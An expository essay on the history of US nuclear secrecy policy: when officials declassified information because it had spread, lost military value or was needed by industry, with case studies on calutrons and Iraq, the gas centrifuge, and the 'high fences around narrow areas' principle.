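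The government's claim is stronger if the author has done more than collect public statements. The open literature on a subject may contain hundreds of statements, many of them wrong or irrelevant. Someone who picks out the few correct ones and explains how they fit together has done work that an adversary would otherwise have to do. The selection may therefore fail the spread test even though each statement in it passes. But much good journalism and most scientific review articles also select and explain public facts, so a rule against combining such facts needs to define narrowly which combinations it covers.

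The lawsuit also undermined the no-comment policy. To get its injunction, the government had to claim that the article contained Restricted Data, and anyone who followed the news could then conclude that Morland had found something worth hiding. If officials had stayed silent, the article could have passed as more speculation, but they would have had no way to stop it.

Meanwhile, the government's control of the subject looked weak. In May 1979 a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union searched the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for documents relevant to the case and found a report that reviewers had declassified by mistake. He had found another there a year earlier, after which the department re-examined about 2,000 weapons reports and reclassified about 100. The law does not allow officials to reclassify Restricted Data once they have declassified it, but they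 had released these documents in error and had never decided to release the facts in them.

Quist says only that later events were complex and that the government eventually dropped the suit. The usual account is that it did so because the information had come out elsewhere, and an injunction against one magazine no longer served any purpose. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

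When the government retreated, it conceded in practice that the secret had spread, but this set no legal rule. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private writer's combination of public facts secret. Zhang and Henderson note that the lower court's decision does not bind other courts, but they think the same reasoning could apply to artificial intelligence. A language model that assembled nuclear-weapon information from public sources might, on their reading, be communicating Restricted Data, even if nobody had given it a secret document. They also question whether controls on information would still be the right tool if an ordinary person could use a model to do Morland's kind of work.

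### The cost of guarding what everyone knows

The arguments about confirmation and combination both favour keeping a secret after it has partly spread. The main argument against doing so is about credibility. If officials guard facts that everyone knows, the people who handle secrets may stop taking the markings seriously and become careless with the facts that still matter. Judges and journalists may also doubt officials who say a publication would be dangerous.

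The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created in the 1990s, traced its origin to the judgement that "unless secrecy is reduced, it cannot be protected". It quoted Senator John Kerry, whose committee had examined thousands of classified documents on prisoners of war and missing servicemen. Kerry thought that at most a couple of hundred of the pages had any current importance as secrets. His estimate is evidence that officials had classified too much, but it does not show that anyone guarded the important pages less carefully as a result, and the credibility argument depends on that claim.

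Nuclear officials accepted the argument anyway and made credibility one of their written criteria. The Department of Energy must also review its classification guides at least every five years, which gives officials a regular chance to notice that a fact has spread.

The rule for doubtful cases now covers only new information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), officials also had to declassify existing information if there was significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

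Credibility can also be a reason against release. *Declassifying Classified Information* lists it as both a possible benefit and a possible risk of declassification, but doesn't explain the risk. Leaks are the obvious example. If officials declassified every fact soon after it leaked, anyone with access to a secret could get it released by giving it to a newspaper.

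## When did nuclear information lose its military value?

Officials may release a secret that no outsider has learned if it would no longer help an adversary. The Tolman Committee and the Department of Energy's 1987 criteria both took technical progress into account.

Technical progress can make a secret less sensitive in at least two ways. The country that holds the secret may stop using the technology, so the secret no longer reveals anything about its current forces. Or the adversary may develop something as good or better, so the secret would save it no work. The first can happen without the second, because a country can abandon a technology that others would still find useful.

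Secrets about quantities can also become less important as the quantities grow. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that the United States had no nuclear weapons available for immediate use. At the time, officials were reluctant to write stockpile numbers even in Top Secret documents. According to the Department of Energy, the subject became much less sensitive as the stockpile grew to tens of thousands of weapons, although officials still kept the actual numbers secret.

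### The review of 1966 to 1968

In 1966 the Commission set up a panel to study its classification policy in detail. The panel finished in 1967, and the Commission carried out its recommendations the following year. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, lists the results:

- **Released:** essentially all information about the Army's compact reactors, one type of reactor from a programme of small power sources for uses such as spacecraft, and isotopic heat sources, which use the heat of radioactive decay.
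- **Kept secret:** weapons, naval reactors, nuclear ramjet and rocket engines, and the two main methods of enriching uranium. The panel also kept secret any other separation method with "a reasonable potential for the practical production" of fissile material in substantial quantities.

Quist does not give the panel's reasons. The panel may have seen little military value in the first list because everything on it supplied power or heat, and none of it was a weapon or a way to make material for one. The standard for enrichment methods depends on what is practical, which varies by country. A method that is impractical for a country with a better one may be the most practical choice for a country that has no better one.

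The Army's programme also shows why officials cannot release everything about a technology as soon as they stop using it. Some of its information stayed secret after 1968 because it might have revealed details of naval propulsion, which was still in use. By the mid-1990s the Army had no nuclear power plants operating or under development. Department of Energy reviewers concluded that the remaining information was unlikely to reveal anything significant about naval propulsion or current military operations, and recommended releasing all of it.

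### The Openness Initiative

In December 1993 the Secretary of Energy, Hazel O'Leary, launched the Openness Initiative to declassify more of the department's information and make it easier for the public to obtain. According to Quist, the end of the Cold War was a major reason for the accompanying policy review. O'Leary was also responding to President Clinton's call for more open government, and the department had contaminated sites to clean up and little public trust. The releases therefore can't be attributed solely to the information losing its military value.

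O'Leary made four main announcements:

| Date | What the department released |
|---|---|
| 7 December 1993 | The fact that it had kept a fifth of all US nuclear tests secret, including some that released radiation into the environment; information on plutonium production and the location of part of the stock; the amount of mercury used in weapons production; information on fusion energy |
| 27 June 1994 | Information on the production of nuclear materials, on nuclear tests and on the weapons stockpile |
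| 6 February 1996 | Further major declassifications, on the day the department put a draft of its policy review out for comment |
| 15 January 1997 | Further major declassifications, on the date of the review's final report |

Reviewers at the Department of Energy thought the American surplus of plutonium and enriched uranium was so large that there was no longer any reason to keep the totals secret. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) similarly argued that exact figures would not influence a country seeking its first weapons, because American stocks were far larger than anything such a country could hope to build.

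To stop anyone from estimating the stockpile, officials had also classified production plans, reactor power levels and the unit costs of weapons. This limited public discussion of safety, the environment and nuclear policy. Once the total for a material was no longer sensitive, officials had less reason to protect the figures that could reveal it.

The committee also wanted officials to reconsider keeping the explosive yields of tests since 1962 secret. It thought the yields were very unlikely to tell other countries anything about weapon design. Releasing them would help scientists calibrate the seismic networks that detect nuclear tests, and so make it easier for other countries to help detect tests, including any by a new adversary.

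Tritium, a radioactive material used in some weapons, was an exception. The United States had much more than it needed, but about half of any tritium stock decays in 12 years, and the country had made none since 1988. If efforts to restart production failed, the stock would eventually fall below what the weapons required, and anyone who knew the total could work out roughly when. Department of Energy reviewers were therefore not comfortable recommending that the total be released. A fact's military value can rise again, and an official who considers only the present surplus may release the fact too early.

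O'Leary called the first announcement the largest declassification in the department's history. Quist accepts that this may be true by volume, but thinks the Smyth Report was probably the most valuable release to countries seeking nuclear weapons. By that measure, the department chose fairly well in 1993, since it told the public a great deal without helping those countries much. But Quist also writes that some declassifications after the policy review went ahead without adequate study.

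### Iraq and the abandoned method

The United States enriched uranium for its first uranium bomb with calutrons, machines that use electromagnetism to separate isotopes. It later stopped using them for production, and the Atomic Energy Commission declassified them in the 1950s. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1992) gives two reasons. Officials thought other countries were unlikely to use such an inefficient and expensive method, and Denmark had already built a calutron and described its construction at an open symposium. In effect, the Commission found that the calutron passed both the military-value test and the spread test.

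After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had been using calutrons in a secret weapons programme. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and that its total value may have been $5–10 billion.

Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb varied. Davis and Kay thought the separation factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from enough material. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a more alarming view, that without the war Iraq would have tested a weapon before the end of 1991. The war stopped the work, so neither estimate could be checked.

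Officials released information about calutrons in the 1950s partly because the machines had seemed slow and inefficient in the 1940s. American intelligence analysts later discounted the possibility that Iraq was using them for the same reason, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the Gulf War revealed that Iraq had them.

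They mistakenly judged the calutron against the alternatives available to the United States. Iraq had fewer alternatives because export controls made advanced enrichment equipment hard to buy. According to the Los Angeles Times, Iraqi scientists instead chose the method that the scientific literature described most completely. High running costs may not have mattered much to a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a bomb.

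### How much did the open literature help?

There is reasonable evidence that Iraq used published information. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons* describes how Iraqi intelligence ran student networks that gave the nuclear programme access to the libraries of American universities and laboratories. The study draws on a report by Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who worked in the programme before going into exile. His account needs some caution, since others have discredited his claim to have led the weapons effort. Hamza reported that poorer countries generally could not obtain reports from American laboratories, which would explain why Iraq needed students to collect them. If he was right, declassified information was not equally available to everyone.

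There is much less evidence that Iraq had American secrets. The National Research Council, relying on the Congressional Research Service and sources in the weapons laboratories, reported that inspectors found no sign of significant Iraqi knowledge of Restricted Data. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that Hamza gave no concrete case of his being involved in obtaining classified American documents. This makes it more likely that Iraq relied on open sources for what it learned from the United States, but it does not show how much those sources contributed.

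Other evidence suggests that the contribution was limited. The CIA calls the calutron programme "largely indigenous", and the Department of Energy study concludes that Iraq's progress was largely independent of American classification policy. Iraq also received technical help from abroad. Even if the United States had kept its calutron reports secret, Iraqi scientists could have read the Danish account, although it may have been less useful.

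The literature probably helped Iraq choose the calutron and saved it some work. No one has shown that Iraq would have failed without American declassification. The case is much better evidence that officials misjudged who might want an old technology than that their decision gave Iraq the means to enrich uranium.

Iraq may have relied so heavily on an old method partly because newer ones were secret. The study argues that Iraq could well have had working weapons before the war if it had obtained enough classified information early on, for example about centrifuges. Inspectors found European centrifuge technology in Iraq, but the calutrons were the country's leading candidate for producing fissile material when the war began.

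### What officials concluded

The Department of Energy study recommended a stricter rule for old technology, under which officials would declassify information that is obsolete by American standards only if they could no longer protect it or had a compelling reason to release it. The study considered the rule especially important for older weapon designs and enrichment methods. It added that the rule would work only if other countries with similar information protected it too.

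Under this rule, the Commission might still have been right to declassify the calutron, because a Danish publication had already described one. But officials could not have counted the method's inefficiency as a reason to do so.

In 1997 the department's reviewers included a shorter version among their general principles, stating that information obsolete by US standards "may still be classified" because it could be useful to terrorists and to countries seeking nuclear weapons. The principle permits secrecy for old technology but does not require it, and it sets no threshold for how useful the information must be.

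The principle came too late to apply to anything the Commission had already released. In the mid-1990s the department's lawyers interpreted the Atomic Energy Act to mean that officials who had declassified a field could not classify new discoveries in it unless the original decision had reserved the right to do so. Under this interpretation, declassifying a whole field as obsolete could also mean giving up control over later improvements to it. The National Research Council committee suggested that the department reconsider the interpretation or ask Congress to change the law.

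### Which adversary?

The Soviet Union was the main adversary for most of the period in which officials applied these tests. By the early 1990s, officials were more worried about states and groups with much less technical ability. The National Research Council committee explained how this changed the value of information. The United States had not needed extreme measures to keep old designs and production techniques from the Soviet Union, which already had its own. A weaker state might find an old design more useful than a modern one because it would have a better chance of building it. The committee described a workable Second World War bomb design as "extremely dangerous" even if the weapon would be less powerful and less reliable than a modern one.

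But the change made information about American strength less useful to adversaries. Soviet planners could have used it to prepare for a nuclear war, but no likely new nuclear state could come close to matching the American arsenal, whatever its exact size.

| Information | Value to the Soviet Union | Value to a state seeking its first weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Old weapon designs and production methods | Little, because it had its own | High, because they may match what the state can build |
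| Size and composition of US stocks | Useful for war planning | Little, because US stocks are far larger than its own could be |
| Detailed modern weapon designs | Useful for improving its weapons or countering American ones | Perhaps no immediate use, but valuable once it has a first weapon |

One retired weapon can therefore involve both kinds of information. Department of Energy reviewers thought that once the United States had dismantled every weapon of a given type, it could release the type's production history, because those weapons no longer contributed to its military strength. But they also wrote that there was "no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design". A design could still help someone build a weapon after the last one of its type had been dismantled.

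Even a fairly advanced country can benefit from information that the United States has had for years. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 but did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968, 16 years after the Americans. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientist in the French programme, later wrote that the information published by *The Progressive* in 1979 would have saved the programme several years in the 1960s. The Department of Energy study cites this as evidence that secrecy can significantly delay advanced weapons, even if it cannot prevent a determined country from building a simple one.

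If officials judge every secret by its value to the least capable adversary that could use it, weapon designs may never become releasable through age, even though the test was meant to let secrets expire. The test may also overstate what information alone can do. Much of the general knowledge needed for a first weapon was already public by the early 1990s. According to the study, access to nuclear materials and certain manufactured parts was probably the main obstacle, and export controls had slowed Pakistan's programme by an estimated five years or more. Old information is worth less to a state that cannot get the materials to use it, but before releasing it, officials would have to be confident that the state won't get them later.

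### Retired reactors

The Department of Energy's 1997 reviewers were more lenient about military reactors. Outside the naval programme, the United States had built 51 of them and retired all but four. The reviewers considered information about retired programmes "generally obsolete" and wanted officials to keep it secret only if it applied to a current programme. This is close to the "obsolete for us" standard that had failed in the Iraqi case.

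The leniency is easier to defend for reactors because the possible harm is smaller. A retired Army power plant is not a weapon, and most civilian reactor technology had been public since the 1950s, so a weaker state would probably learn little new from the Army's version. The reviewers also had a principle protecting information that could help an adversary develop or significantly improve its military reactors. They did not say which principle should prevail if a retired American reactor was better than anything the adversary had.

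Secrecy was not relaxed as much for reactors still in service. When the naval programme reviewed the classification guide for naval propulsion in the mid-1990s, it recommended declassifying or lowering the secrecy of only 21 of the roughly 600 topics.

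## When did commercial need open the files?

In the mid-1950s American officials began to release reactor information because companies needed it to build nuclear power stations. Other countries were publishing reactor data too, which made release easier. But the Atomic Energy Commission chose which documents to review based on how useful they were to industry, and some of what it released could also help a weapons programme.

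On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries cooperate widely on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress followed with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, partly to make information easier for industry to use and partly to let the government share some of it abroad. Under a looser legal standard for release, the Commission began declassifying most of the technology of civilian reactors in April 1955. According to Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, journalists cared less about the plan's hopes for cooperation than about whether it would give away the American secret.

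The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told Congress in its twentieth semiannual report that, by mid-1956, companies and public utilities were planning to spend $358 million on power reactors, more than the government's planned $313 million. No utility could sensibly commit that much without seeing the government's research on the reactors it meant to build.

### The reviews of 1955 to 1957

In October 1954, American, British and Canadian officials met at Harwell and agreed on which reactor information to declassify or move to a lower level of secrecy. The three countries had met about once a year since 1947 to keep their rules for shared wartime information consistent. The Commission based its new declassification guide of July 1955 on the Harwell agreement.

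By then a special review was under way at Oak Ridge. Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers from the Commission's contractors went through 30,773 secret reports and memoranda that might be useful to companies. Quist writes that the review had its own rules, which are now unknown, but the Commission said at the time that the reviewers applied the latest guide. In February 1957 the Commission began a faster review of 18,677 secret documents. About 80 people took part, usually for a week or two each.

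| | 1955–56 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret documents reviewed | 30,773 | 18,677 |
| Declassified | 10,916 (35%) | 9,076 (49%) |
| Lowered to Confidential | 8,574 (28%) | 5,297 (28%) |
| Left at Secret (by subtraction) | 11,283 (37%) | 4,304 (23%) |

Commercial usefulness did not guarantee release. Officials selected the first set of documents because companies might want them, but the reviewers left more than a third at their original classification level.

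The share of documents that reviewers declassified rose from about a third in the first review to almost half in the second, probably because officials had loosened the rules in between. A new guide in December 1956 declassified information on nearly all reactors that served neither the military nor the production of weapons material. In February 1957 the Commission declassified more information from the military programmes. The two reviews may also have covered different kinds of documents, so the increase does not necessarily mean that reviewers had become more lenient about the same kind of report.

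Diplomacy gave officials another reason to declassify quickly. In August 1955 the United Nations held its first conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva, and the United States wanted to present its work there. Much of the technical information it presented had been declassified only because of the agreement with Britain and Canada the previous autumn. Reviewers reportedly read about 11,000 documents for the conference and about 10,000 more for the second Geneva conference in 1958.

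### Readers with a lighter clearance

In both reviews, officials lowered more than a quarter of the documents from Secret to Confidential. Nobody could publish a Confidential report, but far more people could now read it because the Commission had created the "L" clearance under the 1954 Act. This clearance required only a check of federal agencies' records and gave access to Confidential Restricted Data. Officials could then classify most of what companies needed as Confidential.

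This release gave different audiences different levels of access, and much of it was possible because reviewers had downgraded documents. After the first review, the public could in principle read 35 percent of the documents, while an engineer with an L clearance could read 63 percent. After the second, the figures were 49 and 77 percent.

A company also had to hold an access permit. The Commission had issued 912 by the end of June 1956, including 310 in the previous six months. It interpreted industry's need broadly. Holders included consultants, banks and other investors. 47 holders listed an interest in evaluating insurance risks, because an insurer had to know something about how a reactor might fail before it could set a premium.

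The Commission gave permit holders much more than access to old reports. It sent them a classified monthly journal of abstracts, invited them to seminars, let them visit its laboratories and gave them a secret list of the prices the government would pay for plutonium from private reactors. It planned to issue new handbooks in an open version and, where necessary, a classified one. It also began searching its contractors' informal notes for anything industry could use, the kind of initiative the Tolman Committee had recommended ten years earlier.

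The arrangement gave officials more control than publication would have. They knew which companies had the information and could require them to protect it. They could also stop issuing permits if the danger grew, although people who had already read the information would still know it.

A permit could give its holder a commercial advantage. In August 1955 Litton, a company with secret defence contracts, applied for one that would let a manager work in the Commission's facilities. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Clair Daniel Pitts, Jr., Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1959), Litton wanted the information early in case the government later declassified it and released it to industry. A competitor without a permit would have had to wait for publication. Each permit also added people who could leak a secret, and they could outnumber the permits because one company could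 have many cleared employees.

The United States still issues access permits. Under the rules in the eCFR, every applicant must describe how it might use Restricted Data in its business. An applicant for Secret information must also list the categories it wants and explain in detail why it needs each one, such as for a particular construction project. The commercial-need test thus applies to each company as well as to each fact, and it is stricter for more sensitive information.

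### The same knowledge for power stations and bombs

A lighter clearance was not enough for Atoms for Peace, which involved foreign scientists and engineers as well as American companies. The United States could hardly present Confidential papers at an international conference, so officials published a great deal of information, including some with obvious military uses.

Plutonium is the clearest example. By the time a new classification guide took effect in January 1960, nearly all information on the technology of isolating and handling plutonium was open. The power industry could use this information, particularly for breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume. Quist points out that anyone separating plutonium for nuclear weapons could use it too. In 1957 officials had also declassified most methods for processing spent fuel from civilian reactors.

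It is hard to establish how much this helped any particular weapon programme. A country still needed a reactor and the money to build a processing plant. But the case shows a weakness in using commercial need as a reason for release. Officials can show that a power company will benefit from a fact without showing that a bomb programme will benefit less. The company's need is also much easier to observe, because it applies for a permit and explains what it wants to build, while a government that wants a bomb does neither.

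Officials later gave commerce less weight in this field. The Department of Energy's 1993 policy guide listed technology transfer for American commercial interests as one of four aims. In 1997, the department's reviewers wanted to replace those aims with a list of principles. The only principle that mentions business bans using secrecy to restrain competition. Another requires officials to classify any information that could materially help a country produce fissile material for its first weapons. That requirement came too late to prevent the plutonium releases, which officials could not legally reverse.

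### The gas centrifuge

Officials handled the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, in almost the opposite order. The research was largely open at first, but they made new work secret, then relaxed the secrecy when industry needed access.

The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge because its trial machines kept breaking down. After the war, captured German and Austrian scientists solved the main problems in the Soviet Union. One of them, Gernot Zippe, reproduced the work at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960, on an unclassified project for the Atomic Energy Commission. By then West German and Dutch teams were also developing centrifuges openly, hoping to make their own reactor fuel instead of buying it from the United States.

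The Commission's director of classification thought this was dangerous. Marshall (1959), in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, argued that the design had to be classified because it could let an unfriendly country enrich uranium for weapons with little energy. In February 1960, a study by Union Carbide, a Commission contractor, concluded that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build.

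American industry wanted centrifuge work to stay open. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, told Secretary of State Christian Herter that General Electric and Dow Chemical hoped to develop the centrifuge on an unclassified basis. McCone expected secrecy and export controls to work only for a while. In the longer term, he wanted to sell so much cheap American reactor fuel that other countries would have little reason to start enriching their own. This would have met the commercial need without releasing information. However, Burr (2015) notes in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that McCone did not explain how cheap fuel would stop a government that wanted weapons.

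Herter and McCone chose secrecy, and in July 1960 they sent a team to Bonn, The Hague and London. West German officials said they could not legally classify their research if British or Dutch work on the subject was open. The West German government also feared that secrecy would make neighbouring countries suspect it of running a weapons programme, which its treaty commitments forbade. The Commission was willing to consider opening American research if the Germans and Dutch refused to classify theirs.

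West Germany agreed in October 1960 to classify its centrifuge research, and the Netherlands followed early in 1961. Officials later called this a gentlemen's agreement. Britain had already classified its own work. By then someone had leaked the talks to a trade journal, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had run the story on their front pages. Because of the effort to hide the centrifuge, readers around the world had learned that it might be a cheap route to a bomb.

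The agreement covered only new developments, since the Germans could not withdraw what they had published. British experts warned that another country might use the open literature to produce weapons material, though inefficiently. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch project, was more hopeful because the practical know-how was still secret.

Within the United States, officials gave very few people access to centrifuge information. By the end of 1966, some 20,000 people had held clearances for gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method the country used, and about half a million for nuclear weapons information. Burr gives two figures for centrifuge clearances, 495 and 600. In 1965 the Commission restricted private industry's access to its latest centrifuge data.

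### Industry asks again

Commercial need was weak in the United States in 1960 because the government's existing plants could supply the power industry with enriched uranium. It was stronger in Europe, and it grew when Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany formed a consortium, URENCO, to sell enriched uranium. In 1972 the three governments asked for looser rules to help them commercialise the technology.

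In 1974 they declassified some of it but labelled it "Restricted". Readers still needed a clearance, though one that was easier to get than a clearance for Confidential or Secret information. In 1978, when the United States was preparing to build a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, it similarly declassified some information and labelled it "Restricted Use", partly to reduce construction costs. A builder who could hire ordinary subcontractors for more of the work would presumably pay less.

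Officials had created the "Restricted Use" label for one project, the Portsmouth plant. The government cancelled the plant in 1985, but the Department of Energy did not abolish the label until 2000.

By the 1970s, companies had become ready to use the centrifuge, but Quist does not suggest that it had become less dangerous. Releases under the spread test or the military-value test, by contrast, depend on secrecy having become less useful. Commercial need can grow while a secret remains as valuable to an adversary as ever. A middle tier is attractive in such cases because it lets officials give companies the information without publishing it.

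### What did the secrecy achieve?

In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge blueprints from URENCO's Dutch plant. Pakistan used them to build a secret enrichment plant, and Khan's organisation later supplied the technology to Iran and North Korea. The theft came at about the same time as the 1974 relaxation, but this is weak evidence that the relaxation was to blame, because a spy might have taken the drawings whatever their classification. Commercialisation itself may have been a larger risk, since an industrial plant has to give many more people access to the designs than a laboratory does.

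Officials had tried to estimate how long secrecy would delay other countries. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports estimates from two Union Carbide studies of how many years different kinds of country would need to produce weapons material with centrifuges.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with it |
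|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industrial | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Little industry | 8 years, with foreign help | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

By the 1964 estimates, secrecy would delay an advanced country by three years and an intermediate one by two. But the same contractor's estimate for an advanced country without American knowledge had risen by three years since 1960, so the delay from secrecy was no larger than the difference between the contractor's two estimates. The two studies may have made different assumptions about what such a country would already know.

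Historians disagree about how much the controls mattered. The most sceptical is R. Scott Kemp, who argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He bases this partly on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. If he is right, most countries without centrifuges lack them more because they don't want them than because they don't know how to build them. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, calls Kemp's earlier history of the centrifuge the best account of how an abandoned technology became a proliferation concern.

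Other evidence suggests that the secrets were worth having. Feroz Hassan Khan, a historian of the Pakistani programme, writes that A. Q. Khan's help gave Iran a head start. The Department of Energy's 1992 study had made a similar argument about Iraq. Kemp disputes the Iranian example because he thinks Iran would have done better with the simpler type of machine that Zippe had worked on than with the designs A. Q. Khan supplied. Burr writes that secrecy could not stop A. Q. Khan, but that the stolen information was not enough for Pakistan, which also had to buy equipment through secret networks.

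The disagreement is partly about which centrifuge designs the secrecy was supposed to protect. Kemp's argument concerns a basic machine, and much of the research behind such machines was already public when the four governments reached their agreement. The governments were trying to protect later, better designs, which a commercial enrichment company needs to compete but a government that wants a few bombs may not need. Secrecy could therefore have protected those designs fairly well for 15 years and still had only a modest effect on who could build a weapon.

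Union Carbide's centrifuge project supports Kemp. After Zippe's work in Virginia, the Commission paid the company to develop its own centrifuge and connect several machines into a working system, which nobody was known to have done, according to the company's 1960 study. By Kemp's account, a team of no more than 15 people succeeded within 15 months. That is close to the limit in the 15-scientist test of 1945. The comparison is imperfect because the test assumed a college laboratory, while Union Carbide had an industrial contractor's resources and Zippe's results. Still, officials classified the centrifuge because of what it could produce, even though by the 1945 measure it was already one of the easier secrets for someone else to discover.

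## What are high fences around narrow areas, and did they hold?

The tests of spread, military value and commercial need help officials decide about one fact at a time. High fences around narrow areas is a principle for the whole collection of secrets, under which an agency guards a few subjects strictly and releases the rest. Its supporters expect it to improve secrecy as well as openness, because an agency has a limited number of guards and trained reviewers, and the time they spend on trivial facts leaves less for dangerous ones.

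The idea goes back at least to the early 1980s, when some American officials wanted tighter controls on unclassified research because they feared the Soviet Union was using it to catch up in military technology. A panel led by Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, studied the problem in the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) and found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little to it. The panel also suggested that "security by accomplishment" might offer more than "security through secrecy" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012), meaning that a country may protect itself better by staying ahead than by hiding what it knows.

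In 1985 President Reagan issued a similar directive, which the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* (2004) describes. It said that federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify any of it that national security required controlling, which left little room for restrictions short of classification.

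It isn't clear who coined the phrase. The Corson panel is a likely source of the idea, though perhaps not of the exact words. The National Research Council committee put the phrase in quotation marks in 1995, which suggests it was already familiar.

### What the committee recommended

The committee had studied the Department of Energy's secrecy rules at O'Leary's request. In the National Research Council report, it urged the department to limit secrecy to "sharply defined and narrowly circumscribed areas" and proposed two rules for deciding what should stay secret.

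One rule put the burden of proof on people who wanted to classify information. According to the National Research Council, the department had previously given them the benefit of the doubt. Employees had reason to be cautious, since nobody can reliably undo a mistaken release and the department did not reward openness. The committee wanted to count openness in performance reviews and to make officials justify continued secrecy whenever they reviewed a subject.

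Under the committee's other rule, the department should classify information only if the harm from release demonstrably outweighs both the public benefit of release and the cost of trying to prevent it. Suppose a fact would help an adversary slightly, interests almost nobody else, and appears in 10,000 documents. Officials who compare only harm and public benefit will probably keep it secret. Under this rule, they must also count the cost of guarding those documents and eventually paying someone to read them.

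The department put the direct cost of its classification system at nearly $100 million a year, and the committee thought the indirect costs were probably several times higher. The department also held an estimated 280 million classified pages, a figure the committee considered very uncertain. Reviewing them all by the standard method would have taken almost 9,000 person-years.

Quist objects that the two rules seem inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, which makes all information within its definition secret from the start and sets its own standard for release. On his reading, the department could not shift the burden of proof just by changing its philosophy. The department's reviewers evidently saw a similar problem, because they asked Congress to amend the Act so that nuclear information would become secret only when the Secretary of Energy designated it.

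### The review of 1995 to 1997

The department tried to decide what should go inside the fence through the Fundamental Classification Policy Review. Albert Narath, a physicist who had run one of the weapons laboratories, led about 50 experts in seven working groups. The experts all had security clearances, since they had to discuss the secrets to decide which to keep. The department also held public meetings and invited written comments. Many respondents wanted much more openness about health, safety and the environment, but they generally agreed that critical information on weapon design should stay secret.

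Quist is more impressed by the groups' members than by their procedure. Each group met for only four to six one-day sessions and mostly revised drafts that the department's declassification office had written. He says a sceptic might think this made significant changes to the drafts less likely.

The review produced 21 principles, 11 of them general and the rest for particular fields such as weapons and military reactors. Quist counts only four that resemble policy statements, by which he means rules that set which of two aims an official should put first. One of the four allows health, safety and environmental information to be secret only if national security clearly outweighs the public's need to know. Most of the others describe good practice, such as reviewing the guides periodically.

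The reviewers recommended declassification actions on 62 topics and stricter protection for 137. These were a small share of the thousands of topics in the Department of Energy's guides, but a single topic could affect many documents. Many documents were secret only because they connected a particular material with a particular weapons plant. The department expected that declassifying such connections would let it release many of these documents while keeping the details of how weapons used the materials secret.

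The list of 137 topics is itself classified. It covers parts of weapon design and the features that prevent unauthorised use. Existing protection was surprisingly weak. Defense Department staff could get access to most of the material with a clearance based only on a check of federal records. The reviewers wanted a full background investigation for everyone with access, proof that each person needed the information for official duties, and stronger physical security.

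They could not settle on a way to do this. The department could have created a new marking for the most sensitive Restricted Data, but that would have worked only if other agencies, especially the Defense Department, recognised it. It could instead have raised the material to Top Secret, which already had procedures, but these were burdensome, particularly for computer work. Either way, someone would have had to find and re-mark the old documents. The reviewers also worried that people would take less care with secrets just outside the new inner fence.

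The review departed from the committee's advice on one point. Its general principles required the government to justify secrecy by an "identifiable risk to national security". But in judging whether weapons information might help terrorists or countries seeking their first bomb, officials were "to err on the side of protection rather than disclosure". So the burden of proof shifted to the government except on the most dangerous subjects. This is a reasonable way to combine high fences with narrow areas, but it makes the definition of the dangerous subjects much more important, because a fact placed in the wrong category is judged under the opposite presumption.

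The recommendations took effect slowly. In August 1997, members of a panel advising the Secretary on openness reported that other agencies had not yet agreed to all the recommendations (Meserve, Albright and colleagues, 1997). Reviewers would keep following the old rules until officials rewrote the guides.

### Where the line runs

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 1045.80, now publicly outlines the fence. It lists six areas of information that officials presume to be Restricted Data and 14 that they presume to be unclassified. Some subjects are split between the two lists.

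| Subject | Presumed open | Presumed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not share or need |
| Production of nuclear materials | General descriptions and theory of operation | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Nuclear tests | The fact, time, place and approximate yield of US tests | Yields and capabilities of specific weapons that relate to their military use |
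| Weapon safety | The fact that weapons have certain safety features | Vulnerabilities to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorised use |
| Quantities | The department's total stocks of nuclear material, unless they reveal the size of the weapons stockpile | Where specific weapons are deployed |

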